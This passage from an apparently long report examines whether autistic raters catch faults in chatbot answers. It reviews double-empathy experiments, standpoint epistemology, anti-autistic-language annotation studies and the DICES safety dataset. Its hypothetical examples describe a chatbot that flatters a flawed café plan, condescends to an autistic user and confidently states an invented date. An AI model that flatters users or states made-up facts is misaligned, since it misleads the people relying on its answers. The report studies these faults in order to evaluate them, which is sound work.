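Participants heard these sentences instead of reading them, so slow reading can't explain the difference. Lower verbal ability might, since the group with reading difficulties also did worse on a vocabulary test. Chatbots seldom make grammatical mistakes of this sort. A dyslexic rater might overlook a wrong verb and still know that a date is wrong, so the result shouldn't count against hiring dyslexic people to check facts. A test with spoken sentences can't show whether they miss more factual errors in long written answers.

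### One answer in three wordings

Suppose a user asks whether they can add memory to their laptop. Seven in ten laptops of that model have a spare slot, and the user hasn't said which version they own. A chatbot could give any of these answers:

- **Blunt:** "Yes, you can add more memory."
- **Hedged:** "Most versions of that laptop have a spare slot."
- **Over-hedged:** "It may be possible with some versions, though results could vary, and you might wish to consult a qualified technician."

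The blunt answer contains no hedge to interpret, so the language experiments predict no difference between autistic and non-autistic raters. Both would need to know, or think to ask, whether all versions of the laptop are the same. More autistic raters would think to ask if autistic people do reason more deliberately, but neurotype would make no difference if Taylor and colleagues are right. The Dunning–Kruger study supports no clear prediction, since a modest rater could either look up the laptop or trust the chatbot.

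The hedged answer never says yes or no, so the user has to infer that the upgrade will probably work but might not. Going by Wilson and Bishop's accuracy figures, about 89% of autistic raters and 93% of other raters would interpret an indirect reply like this correctly. But some raters who understood it might still prefer the blunt answer because uncertainty bothers them. If uncertainty bothers autistic raters more often, they could reward misleading confidence more often, even though some people expect them to detect it.

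The over-hedged answer understates the odds. In the circle experiment, both groups used "some" mostly for 10 to 40 circles out of 100, so both would probably read "some versions" as well under seven in ten. Autistic participants were slightly less inclined to choose the most informative word. If they judge other people's words by the same standard, they might mind this vagueness slightly less.

Autistic adults might nevertheless give the over-hedged answer a lower score than other raters do. If they reject underinformative sentences as completely as the children in Schaeken and colleagues' experiment did, they would give it 1 out of 5 where other raters gave it 3. If raters were only asked to choose between the hedged and over-hedged answers, both groups could pick the hedged one, and the data would not show this difference.

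## Two experiments on the double empathy problem

When autistic adults misjudge a liar or miss an implied meaning, the error could come from a mismatch between the speaker's way of communicating and the listener's, though researchers usually attribute it to autism itself. The double empathy problem is the best-known version of this idea. Such a mismatch might also matter when someone reads a chatbot's answers, which some autistic users find too neurotypical. One research group has tested the double empathy problem twice with the same method and got different results.

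### Milton's thesis

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton set out the thesis in a short essay, *On the ontological status of autism* (Milton, 2012). He was arguing against the view that autism is a deficit in "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and intend. On that view, when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the autistic person's impairment is to blame. Milton replied that the problem lies in the interaction. He called it double because two people who experience the world differently each misread the other. He wrote that psychologists credit neurotypical people with empathy, but that neurotypical people's guesses about autistic minds are often "wildly inaccurate".

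Milton also thought that autistic people run into these misunderstandings all the time, while most neurotypical people rarely do. In his view, many autistic people have therefore learned more about neurotypical society than neurotypical people have learned about them, perhaps because they have to get by in it.

This second idea leads to a different prediction about raters than the first. If a mismatch impairs understanding, autistic raters should misread a chatbot that writes like a neurotypical person. But if autistic people have had to study neurotypical habits, they should read the chatbot well, and might notice things that neurotypical readers take for granted.

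Milton's essay contained no measurements. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, in *Do you feel me?* (2024), trace its thesis to his own experience, anecdotes and limited qualitative data. Psychologists still disagree about whether the thesis is precise enough to test. Livingston and colleagues argue in *The double empathy problem* (2024) that it is poorly conceptualised and that researchers confuse it with other ideas. Bollen and van Grunsven reply, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, that autism research urgently needs the alternative it offers. The thesis does make at least one clear prediction, which is that two autistic people should communicate better than an autistic and a non-autistic person do.

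### Nine chains and a story about a bear

In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested that prediction with a diffusion chain, a controlled version of the children's game of telephone. A researcher read a story to the first person and left the room. The first person then retold it from memory to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on until the last person told it aloud with no listener. Only the teller and listener were in the room for each retelling. The others waited in separate rooms so that nobody could overhear a detail their own teller left out. The story had 30 details, and each person's score was the number they passed on. It followed a bear on a surreal adventure, which made it hard to fill gaps by guessing.

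The experiment had 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. Participants knew which kind of chain they were in. On average, people passed on 13.0 details in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed ones. This is evidence against the idea that autistic people are simply bad at communicating, because the all-autistic chains would then have done worst.

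Crompton and colleagues describe the loss of detail as steeper in the mixed chains, but their regression gives a different picture:

non-autistic chains: details = 22.10 − 2.15 × position in chain

mixed chains: details = 16.06 − 1.58 × position in chain

The gap is about 5.5 details at the first position and 1.5 at the eighth. So the mixed chains fell behind at the start and then lost fewer details per step, probably because they had fewer left to lose. Their first tellers passed on 23, 15 and 15 details, compared with 25, 20 and 19 in the non-autistic chains. All six first tellers were non-autistic and had just heard the story from the researcher. The researchers suggest that those in the mixed chains may have felt anxious or simplified the story for an autistic listener, but two of them may just have had poor memories.

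The mixed chains' poor start doesn't fully explain their lower scores. When the researchers recalculated each score as a percentage of what the chain's first teller had passed on, the mixed chains still averaged 52%, compared with 59% for non-autistic chains and 64% for autistic ones.

A more serious weakness is that the study had only nine chains, three of each kind. People can only pass on what they have heard, so one forgetful person near the start lowers the score of everyone who follows. The analysis still treated the 72 participants as separate observations. Nine chains are very little evidence for a claim about how autistic and non-autistic people communicate.

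### The replication

In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people in 54 chains of six, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. A journal had accepted their plan before anyone knew the results, so they could not quietly change their predictions afterwards.

They also fixed some problems with the first design. Half of the mixed chains now began with an autistic person. Each chain passed on two texts of 30 details, a new surreal story and a passage of obscure scientific facts. About two-thirds of participants knew which kind of chain they were in.

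This time, the mixed chains did about as well as the others. The researchers tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The story data were 7.91 times as likely under a simpler model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, and the facts data were 125.0 times as likely. Unlike a non-significant result alone, these figures are evidence that the type of chain made little difference, especially for facts.

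The autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic chains, by about three extra details out of 30 between the first person and the sixth. This difference may well be due to chance. The researchers had not predicted it, it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and they report nothing similar for the facts. The Bayes factor of 7.91 also counts against it, because the less supported model was the one that allowed for different rates of decline.

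According to the researchers, whether participants knew their partners' neurotypes had negligible effects on the number of details. But the Bayes factors were 0.85 and 0.41, which are too close to 1 to show much either way.

Participants also rated their rapport with the person who told them the text and the person they told it to. The ratings covered enjoyment, ease, success, friendliness and awkwardness, for a total of up to 500 points. The table shows how far the mixed and autistic chains fell below the non-autistic ones.

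| Who rated the rapport | Mixed chains | Autistic chains |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (the person telling) | −35.8 | −33.3 |
| Learner (the person listening) | −22.3 | −20.8 (not significant) |

In their discussion, Crompton and colleagues write that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other and that people preferred learning from someone of their own neurotype. The table doesn't support this for autistic people, since rapport was less than three points higher in the autistic chains than in the mixed ones. In the 2020 experiment, too, the evidence that mixed chains had lower rapport was stronger in the comparison with non-autistic chains than in the comparison with autistic ones.

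Learners who knew their teacher's neurotype rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who didn't. For teachers, the difference was about 18 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Rapport and how well people take in what they are told are therefore worth measuring separately.

### Why the results might differ

The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the second sample was more varied. It included a wider range of ages, genders, ethnicities and IQ scores, and more people who identified as autistic without a diagnosis. Two people may get on because they are the same age or gender, and this could hide any effect of neurotype. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. If ordinary variety can hide the effect, though, the effect can't be very large, and a company's raters are likely to be varied too.

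Masking is another possible explanation. The autistic participants averaged about 29 years old in the replication and 37 in the original, and autistic people report masking less as they get older. The younger participants may have worked harder to communicate in a neurotypical way, which would have helped the mixed chains. This is a guess, because nobody measured masking.

The researchers also suggest that retelling a text is too artificial to capture the difficulties of real conversation. That may be true, but it can't explain why the two experiments disagree, since both used the same kind of task. For this report, the artificiality is almost an advantage, because listening to a text without being able to influence it is closer to a rater's job than chatting with a stranger is.

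The simplest explanation is that the first result was partly luck. With only three chains of each type, a few participants with good or bad memories could have produced it. The replication had six times as many chains, so it deserves far more weight.

### How people judge each other

Passing on a story tests memory and clarity, whereas rating means judging what someone else produced. A few researchers have studied how observers judge autistic and non-autistic people, but most of the observers were non-autistic.

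Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, showed 102 non-autistic students videos of five-minute conversations between strangers. The students did not know who was autistic. On an eight-point scale, they rated their own enjoyment at 4.83 for two non-autistic people, 4.17 for two autistic people and 3.90 for a mixed pair. They also rated conversations between non-autistic people as smoother than mixed ones. The mixed pairs came last on most measures, as Milton's thesis would predict, but not significantly below the autistic pairs. Students also rated autistic people as more awkward and as less trustworthy, likable and intelligent, whoever they were talking to.

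The study had no autistic observers, so it can't show whether the two groups judge differently. DeBrabander and colleagues compared them in *The influence of interpersonal synchrony and autism on impressions of dyadic interactions*. Both groups rated autistic people less favourably on half of the character traits and on three of four measures of willingness to socialise. The main difference was that autistic observers' wish to hang out with someone depended less on that person's neurotype. *Autistic adults form first impressions from voices in similar ways* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that the two groups also judged the trustworthiness of voices similarly.

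When planning their replication, Crompton and colleagues decided against having outside observers rate rapport, partly because autistic observers share much of the bias against autistic people. They concluded that adding autistic judges would not be enough to remove this bias. Autistic people recruited to rate AI answers may likewise have absorbed majority ideas of what a good answer sounds like.

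Unlike opinions of other people, guesses about what they feel or think can be checked. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, 81 people from the general population watched videos of two autistic and two non-autistic narrators describing emotional events. They continuously rated how strongly the narrator felt, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. For happy stories, the correlation averaged 0.78 with autistic narrators and 0.87 with non-autistic ones. The gap was smaller for sadness and not significant for anger or fear. Viewers with high AQ scores had as much trouble with the autistic narrators as everyone else did. The researchers did not ask about diagnoses and acknowledge that they tested only one side of the problem. With two narrators in each group, the result could also reflect how those particular people express themselves.

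*Mutual (Mis)Understanding* tested how well autistic and non-autistic adults read people from both groups. The researchers filmed conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person, who later wrote down what they had been thinking. Another 55 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults then watched the videos and guessed those thoughts, without being told who was autistic. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, autistic viewers were no better than non-autistic viewers at reading autistic people, and they were less accurate overall, whichever person they were watching. Both groups also found autistic people harder to read. Since every filmed pair was mixed, the autistic people in the videos may have been masking, which could have hidden an advantage for autistic viewers.

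BFHU's *When We Misread Autistic People* (2026), a press release about another such study, reaches a less negative conclusion. It suggests that a mismatch may explain these misreadings better than a lack of empathy. Overall, the experiments give reasonable support to the idea that non-autistic people misread autistic people, but much less to the idea that autistic people understand each other especially well.

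### From people to chatbots

Milton's thesis is about two people who each misunderstand the other, so it can't apply directly to one person rating a text written by a model, which has no neurotype. A narrower version might apply, in that a chatbot's default tone and manner may follow the habits of the neurotypical majority, because most of its training text and most of its raters probably come from that majority. Crompton and colleagues mention that learning algorithms reproduce normative biases, but they were discussing automated tools for judging rapport. None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot's writing is closer to the way neurotypical people communicate.

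Suppose it is, and an autistic rater reads the reply that praises the café plan. The mismatch would help the rater notice the fault only if the neurotypical habit were also what hid it. That may be so here, since a reader used to friendly compliments could accept "wonderfully thoughtful" without questioning it. But effusive praise may have more to do with customer service than with neurotype, and plenty of neurotypical people find it irritating.

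The mismatch would also have to occur in writing, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, showed 214 students ten seconds of speech from each of 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. Each student got either video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image or a written transcript. The autistic speakers got lower ratings in every format except the transcript. How the speakers looked and sounded apparently put the students off, and a chatbot's written answer has no face or voice. Still, ten seconds of speech is only a few sentences, and the researchers did not test how autistic people react to neurotypical writing.

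Even a rater who finds the praise strange might mark the answer down for gushing without comparing the rent with the takings. That rater would give the same low score to a gushing answer about a good plan.

A mismatch between a rater and an answer's tone produces false alarms. Suppose raters read 100 chatty answers, 20 of which leave out something important. A rater who finds the tone normal flags 10 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound answers. A rater who finds it jarring flags 15 of the 20 and 40 of the 80. If the company counts only the faults caught, the second rater looks 50% better, but 40 of that rater's 55 flags are mistaken, compared with 8 of the first rater's 18.

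Mismatches between people seem to cause false alarms. Jones and colleagues cite research in which non-autistic observers wrongly saw autistic people as deceptive and lacking credibility, because they took something unusual about them as a sign of dishonesty. If autistic raters treated a chatbot's unfamiliar manner the same way, they would become more suspicious but no more accurate.

Milton suggests that autistic people have learned neurotypical habits out of necessity, which might help them as raters. Someone who has consciously learned when people say "what a great idea" out of politeness may be quicker to recognise an empty compliment from a chatbot. The thought-guessing experiment doesn't support this, because autistic viewers were worse at reading non-autistic people too. But guessing a stranger's thoughts from a video is a different skill from knowing what a stock phrase usually means,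 and nobody appears to have tested the second skill.

A mismatch might even make autistic raters less alert to misleading confidence. The model gave the invented date for the library's opening in a short, plain sentence with no social padding. Crompton and colleagues note that autistic people often communicate directly and welcome directness from each other. A blunt false statement might therefore seem more natural to an autistic rater than to a neurotypical one, and nothing in its phrasing would prompt either rater to check the date.

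If a mismatch affects which faults people notice, changing the model's conversational style should change who notices them. Autistic raters might catch more faults than non-autistic raters in chatty answers but fewer in terse ones. If autistic raters instead caught more in both, the cause would have to be something other than a mismatch, such as more careful reading.

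## Standpoint epistemology and the labelling of anti-autistic language

Milton's idea that autistic people have had to study neurotypical society, while few neurotypical people return the effort, resembles an older philosophical view called standpoint epistemology. It holds that social position shapes what people can know, and that some marginalised positions can yield better knowledge of some matters. If this holds for raters, autistic people might notice certain failures because of how others have treated them, even if they perceive and reason like everyone else. The experiments on conformity, hedging and lie detection could easily have missed such an advantage, because their tasks did not involve the treatment of autistic people. Labelling language that demeans autistic people is a better test.

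### Situated, advantaged and achieved knowledge

Standpoint epistemology grew out of Marxism. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock, the philosopher of science Sandra Harding and others adapted the idea of a working-class standpoint to women, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*. Hartsock wrote in 1983 that feminist standpoints offer "a particular and privileged vantage point on male supremacy". Harding argued in 1992 that thinking that starts from marginal lives raises more critical questions about the social order and so produces knowledge that is "less partial and distorted".

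*Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole, 2023), a recent defence of the theory, divides it into three claims. The mildest is that knowledge is situated, meaning that people's social identity and material conditions affect what they experience and therefore what they know. Few people would dispute that someone who often experiences sexism has had more chances to learn what it looks like.

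A stronger claim is that some marginalised positions give people an advantage. Toole says a person has an advantage on a question if they have more relevant evidence or handle the evidence more competently. If two friends work out a restaurant bill in their heads, one may have an advantage because they have read the bill or because they have drunk less wine. Similarly, someone with a physical disability probably has evidence about an inaccessible city block that an able-bodied designer lacks. Toole adds that people who depend on a more powerful group often have to anticipate how that group sees things, while the powerful can manage without doing the same for them.

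Toole's last claim is that people have to achieve the best knowledge through consciousness-raising, which means comparing experiences with others, finding patterns in them and developing concepts to describe the patterns. She likens this to medical training. A patient and a doctor can read the same file listing anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face, but only the doctor will suspect high blood pressure. Likewise, a person who has learned the concept of colourism may notice that magazines favour light-skinned Black actresses, which a reader without the concept could overlook. Since training is open to anyone, Toole concludes that belonging to a marginalised group is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of knowledge.

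Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, says that everyone in the debate now rejects two ideas that critics often attribute to standpoint philosophers: that all members of a group share some essential way of knowing, and that marginalised people automatically know better. Hartsock had come closest to the first idea by using psychoanalysis to explain how women come to think as they do. Harding objected in 1986 that the traits supposedly distinctive of women closely matched those that other writers had attributed to Africans of both sexes. If so, being raised as a girl could not explain these traits, and a shared history of domination was a likelier cause.

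Harding's objection raises a similar question about autism. An autistic rater might spot an insult because autistic people process language differently, or because the rater has heard it before. Standpoint epistemology supports only the second explanation. A person who learned at 45 that they were autistic might think in the same way as someone diagnosed at five, but have a very different history of special schools, therapies and other people's assumptions.

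### Does being oppressed do the work?

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, since they usually have more relevant experience and more reason to think about it, but argues that being oppressed gives them no advantage in principle. In passages that Vanello (2025) quotes in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Dror says that what makes oppression wrong is largely objective, such as unequal treatment or restricted freedom, so the truth of claims about it doesn't depend on how one person feels. Dror concludes that because others could acquire the same knowledge with effort, they are to blame if they remain ignorant of oppression.

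Toole can accept most of this, since she also thinks that outsiders can learn. Vanello replies that both of them overlook the pain a wronged person feels in having to make sense of their own life as the life of someone to whom this happened. Causing this pain is part of what made the act wrong, so understanding the pain is a way of understanding the wrong. Vanello compares Holocaust survivors with historians of the Holocaust. The historians may know far more about its causes, but nobody would think that their lectures could replace the survivors' testimony. Vanello concludes only that victims understand something that others don't, not that they are in a better position overall. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, similarly argue that oppression can bring an emotional advantage as well as an intellectual one.

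Dror's argument implies that a well-read non-autistic rater could identify anti-autistic sentences as well as an autistic rater if the judgment depends only on recognising known stereotypes. But if it also depends on knowing what it is like to hear such things said about oneself for years, an autistic rater has knowledge that reading alone would not supply.

Even on Dror's view, a company might have a reason to prefer autistic raters for this job. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a short philosophical essay from 2024, points out that social position can serve as a proxy for whatever gives people an advantage when nobody can observe that directly. But a company that can test whether applicants recognise common stereotypes has less need to infer it from their neurotype.

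### Which faults the theory covers

Standpoint epistemology gives no reason to expect a general talent for finding faults. Wylie argues that it is always an open question which features of a person's position matter for a particular inquiry. In a later paper, *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie describes the difference that social position makes as "contingent, problem or domain-specific".

The theory therefore predicts that autistic raters have an advantage on matters involving how people treat autistic people. It predicts no advantage in spotting the library's invented opening date or the missing £500 in the café plan, because having been patronised or excluded doesn't help a rater notice either error.

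The theory does apply to some cases of flattery and false confidence. An autistic user might mention their diagnosis while asking about the café, and the model might reply that it is inspiring to see someone like them dream so big. The reply is sycophantic, and also condescending in a way that many autistic people will have met before. *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025) classes this sort of condescension as implicitly ableist in its annotation guidelines. A model might also state confidently that autistic people don't want friends. An autistic rater could recognise that as false from their own life, although one person's life is limited evidence about autistic people in general.

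Autistic raters could be better at recognising anti-autistic language without being better at recognising sycophancy in general. But if they had no advantage even with anti-autistic language, the standpoint argument would give little reason to expect one elsewhere.

### 2,400 sentences and nine annotators

Naba Rizvi, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has led a series of studies on how people and models label anti-autistic language. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) provides the central dataset, 2,400 sentences from Reddit containing words related to autism or disability. Nine undergraduate volunteers labelled them in three teams of three. Each team read 800 sentences, with neighbouring sentences for context, and marked each one as ableist, not ableist or needing more context.

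The volunteers first attended an orientation on the history of discrimination against autistic people. They learned, for example, how "at least" changes the meaning of "At least I am not autistic." They also received a glossary of medical abbreviations, slang and organisations such as Autism Speaks, a charity that many autistic activists criticise. All the volunteers, whatever their neurotype, took this training, which resembles a short course of what Toole calls consciousness-raising.

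Agreement was low all the same. The researchers measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' average kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They used the "ableist" label about 14% of the time, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on about 76% of sentences. A kappa of 0.25 therefore means the annotators agreed on roughly 82%.

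The researchers gave each sentence the label chosen by most of its three annotators, which made 242 sentences ableist. In total, the annotators had applied the "ableist" label 1,023 times. If all three had agreed on each of the 242 sentences, 297 other sentences would have been labelled ableist by only one annotator. If only two had agreed on each, there would be 539 such sentences. In both cases, more sentences were labelled ableist by a single annotator than by a majority. The researchers published every individual label, so others can study these disagreements.

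Nearly half of the 100 most disputed sentences used medical terminology or stereotypes. One used "functioning labels", such as high-functioning or low-functioning, which many activists reject because they rank autistic people by their usefulness. The annotators could not tell whether its writer was autistic. The researchers settled on "not ableist" for such cases, partly to avoid censoring an autistic person who was asking for advice. Annotators who disagreed about that sentence had all seen the functioning labels but differed over whether using them was a fault, and possibly over what a moderator might do with a sentence marked "ableist".

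AUTALIC alone does not show whether the annotators' neurotype affected the labels. It reports that at least three of the nine annotators identified as neurodivergent, which could include ADHD or dyslexia, and it keeps individual identities private.

### Giving some annotators more weight

In later work, *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whose labels deserved more trust. Their annotators took three tests: the AQ, the Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale and an implicit association test. The Societal Attitudes scale measures explicit acceptance by asking, for instance, whether autistic people should be able to go to university. The implicit association test times how fast people sort words. Someone who is quicker when "autism" shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words may have a bias that they would not admit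 to.

Three of the nine annotators scored above the researchers' AQ cut-off of 26 out of 50, which they treat as a sign that a person might be autistic. These are not necessarily the same three people who called themselves neurodivergent.

A further study, *Annotator positionality as signal* (2026), combined the test results into a weight for each annotator. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, then used the weighted labels as their standard of truth. To calculate the weights, the researchers rescaled each test so that the lowest scorer got 0 and the highest got 1, and reversed the implicit test so that less bias counted as better. They then averaged the three results and compared each annotator with their team:

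trust score = (AQ + explicit acceptance + low implicit bias) / 3

weight = annotator's trust score / team's average trust score

An annotator with a trust score of 0.6 in a team averaging 0.5 would get a weight of 1.2. The real weights ranged only from 0.881 to 1.168, which is too narrow to change much. In a team of three, the weights add up to 3, so an annotator who disagreed with the other two would need a weight above 1.5 to outvote them. The most trusted annotator would have only 39% of the total weight. The weights could still affect a label if the cut-off were lower than half, or if they broke a tie in a team with an even number of people.

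The researchers calculated how much each weighting scheme changed the agreement between the human labels and labels from language models. They measured agreement in kappa, across 23 combinations of model and prompt.

| What the weights reflected | Change in models' agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| All three tests | −0.012, small but consistent |
| Implicit bias only | Lower (p about .001 or less) |
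| Explicit acceptance only | +0.006 (p = .013) |
| AQ only | No significant change (p = .651) |

The one scheme that concerned autistic traits alone had no detectable effect. The combined scheme had a consistent but tiny effect, since switching between schemes changed a single model's agreement by at most 0.059. None of these numbers measures how accurate the annotators were. The models' agreement might have fallen because the weighted labels captured something the models had missed, or because the labels had become slightly noisier.

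Rizvi and colleagues also report that annotators with more accepting attitudes tended to label fewer sentences ableist, while reducing the influence of implicitly biased annotators made the labels stricter. This makes it harder to justify a formula that counts both acceptance and low implicit bias as signs of reliability. Accepting annotators may have recognised friendly talk among autistic people that others mistook for insults, or they may have been too lenient, and we can't tell which from the scores.

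In the weighting study, annotators with high AQ scores agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.208, and those with high bias scores at 0.016, which is barely better than chance. This difference does not establish that the high-AQ annotators shared an understanding that the biased ones lacked, because neither group was compared with its natural counterpart, annotators with low AQ scores or low bias scores. People can also agree because they share a blind spot. The high-AQ figure is below the average of 0.25 for AUTALIC as a whole, although the two calculations may not cover the same sentences.

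### Choosing the weights chooses the truth

The weighted labels can't show that autistic annotators are more reliable, because the formula already gives more weight to annotators with high AQ scores. An annotator with more weight has more influence on the final label, and so looks more accurate when their work is checked against it. If the researchers had given more weight to low AQ scores, the same check would have favoured annotators with low scores.

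A better argument for the weights is that the people a word targets should have more say in whether it is demeaning. On this view, autistic people's verdicts partly determine what counts as anti-autistic, so there is no separate truth for them to detect. This position is reasonable and avoids the circularity, but it supports giving autistic people more authority over the label without showing that they notice more. It would also require a large and varied group of autistic people, and three students with high questionnaire scores are a poor substitute.

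The AQ is a strange choice for testing standpoint epistemology. Its items ask about traits such as noticing small sounds or being drawn to people more than to objects. None of the examples given in the study asks whether anyone has bullied or patronised the person, or whether they have discussed such experiences with others. Toole admits that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint, and a test of autistic traits doesn't solve that problem. The AQ result is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Autistic traits may make no difference to this task, or the orientation may have already taught everyone what an autistic annotator might have known. With nine people and such similar weights, the study could also have missed a difference.

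Some questions about the sentences have answers that don't depend on anyone's vote. One Reddit user asked, "Was autism speak good back in the day". The two autistic annotators in *Algorithmic Fragility* took this as a sincere question about the charity Autism Speaks. Mistral NeMo, one of the models in the study, interpreted it as being about the way autistic people talk. The annotators were surely right, however their votes are weighted.

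Another sentence came from someone whose mother had made them laugh with a story while still denying that they were autistic. The annotators recognised it as a family anecdote, but a small DeepSeek model labelled it ableist, with the explanation that the mother's denial treated autism as a problem. Rizvi and colleagues attribute such differences to the annotators' inside knowledge of the autistic community, and argue that better prompts can't make up for a model's lack of it. The evidence for the claim about prompts is thin, because it comes from 15 sentences and models with at most 20 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest systems of 2026.

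The comparison also included no non-autistic people. Anyone who had read AUTALIC's glossary would know what Autism Speaks is, so these examples show that background knowledge matters, but not that only autistic people have it. This fits Toole's claim that outsiders can learn.

### Autistic annotators who disagree

The researchers drew 100 sentences at random from AUTALIC and asked the same two annotators to label them independently. The annotators gave different labels to 52, when about 50 would be expected if each had labelled by tossing a coin.

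An earlier account makes that figure less certain. *Beyond Keywords* describes what seems to be the same exercise, in which two graduate students who identified as autistic labelled sentences and discussed their disagreements. Rizvi and colleagues report that the final set of 283 sentences contained only those with full agreement, and that the students wrote justifications for 52 of them. In the later account, however, the 52 sentences are the disputed ones. These may be two separate sets of the same size, but the exact rate deserves little weight until the researchers clarify this.

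A real disagreement would not be surprising. Wohn and colleagues' interviewees also split sharply over cautious advice to autistic users. The two annotators disagreed on three of the 15 sentences that the researchers studied in detail, and their reasons differed consistently. One was cautious about calling anything anti-autistic. The other found subtler harms by drawing on knowledge of the politics of autism organisations and of applied behaviour analysis, a therapy meant to reduce autistic behaviours. Both were autistic, but they brought different knowledge and standards, as a theory of achieved standpoints would predict.

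For some ambiguous sentences, the annotators considered several readings and declined to choose one, while most of the models labelled the sentences "anti-autistic". A yes-or-no form would have hidden the annotators' uncertainty.

A company that hires one autistic rater will get that person's view of what is demeaning, and a second autistic rater might well disagree. If the company hires both and averages their labels, it may end up with a label that neither would defend.

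### Discussion and agreement

If people achieve a standpoint by comparing experiences, annotators who talk to one another should notice more. *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* comes closest to trying this. Six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit over several rounds and discussed the difficult ones after each round. Their agreement rose from about −0.3, which is worse than chance, to about 0.2 in the second round, and eventually reached a moderate level.

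Besides discussing their labels, the annotators labelled new sentences in every round, and the researchers kept revising the categories in response to complaints. At first, annotators had to separate implicit from explicit ableism. By the end, they preferred a simple choice between anti-autistic and not. Rizvi and colleagues converted all the scores to that two-way choice to make them comparable, but annotators may still be more consistent when they choose between two categories than when they choose among four or five. No comparison group used the new categories without the discussions, so the study can't show how much the discussions helped.

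Discussion changed how the annotators read some sentences. One, from a description of research, said that young children with autism had shown an "atypical response to the expression of fear". The annotators first called it implicitly ableist. After discussing the assumption that there is a normal brain from which autistic people deviate, they called it explicitly ableist. Toole might well say that a new concept had helped them notice ableism that was already there. A sceptic could answer that "atypical" is a fair word for an uncommon response, and that the annotators had talked themselves into a harsher standard, which could also explain their higher agreement.

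Social pressure seems to have played a part. In the group sessions, annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. Half of the annotators had privately labelled certain sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic, yet as a group they labelled all of these explicitly anti-autistic. Few people want to defend a slur in front of colleagues. In most of the conformity experiments with adults, autistic participants conformed about as much as neurotypical ones, so a mostly neurodivergent group would have no special protection from this pressure. Asking everyone to label the sentences again in private some weeks later would have helped to distinguish learning from conformity.

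The researchers also tried comparisons, the method that chatbot developers prefer, showing annotators two sentences and asking which was more ableist. Comparisons produced the lowest agreement and took twice as long as labelling on a scale. This may be because many of the sentences were harmless. If nine in ten were, as in AUTALIC, about four in five pairs would have contained two harmless sentences, and the annotators would still have had to pick one.

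## How much rater demographics change safety judgements

The studies of anti-autistic language used at most nine annotators, too few to measure how much a rater's background matters. Larger studies have measured this for race, gender and age, mostly by asking people whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They aren't direct evidence about autistic raters, but they give some idea of how much judgements tend to differ between groups.

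### The DICES dataset

The most useful of these studies, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), produced a public dataset from Google called DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). It contains two sets of conversations, drawn from about 8,000 short ones in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an undesirable answer. In the first set, 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. Another 123 raters, all in the United States, judged every conversation in the second set of 350. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, so DICES makes it unusually easy to compare how groups judge the same reply.

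Raters in the second set judged only the chatbot's last reply. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers counted the verdict as "unsafe". About a third of the verdicts were "unsafe" and 60% were "safe".

The researchers recruited the 123 raters to balance race and age group. An optional survey also covered gender, sexual orientation, education, native language and whether the person identified as having any disability. It had no question about autism, ADHD or any other neurotype. Autistic raters could have answered the disability question either way, and a "yes" could also have come from someone with a physical disability. At the WHO's estimate of 1 autistic person in 127, about one of the raters would have been autistic.

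The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses both sets, lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign, though someone checked each case by hand. This is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it could also catch a careful one who notices what nobody else does, so a study of neurotype would need a different filter.

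### One reply and 104 raters

Homan and colleagues open their paper with a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree". The chatbot answered "Great!" and said it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 remaining raters, 61 called this reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). The researchers suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

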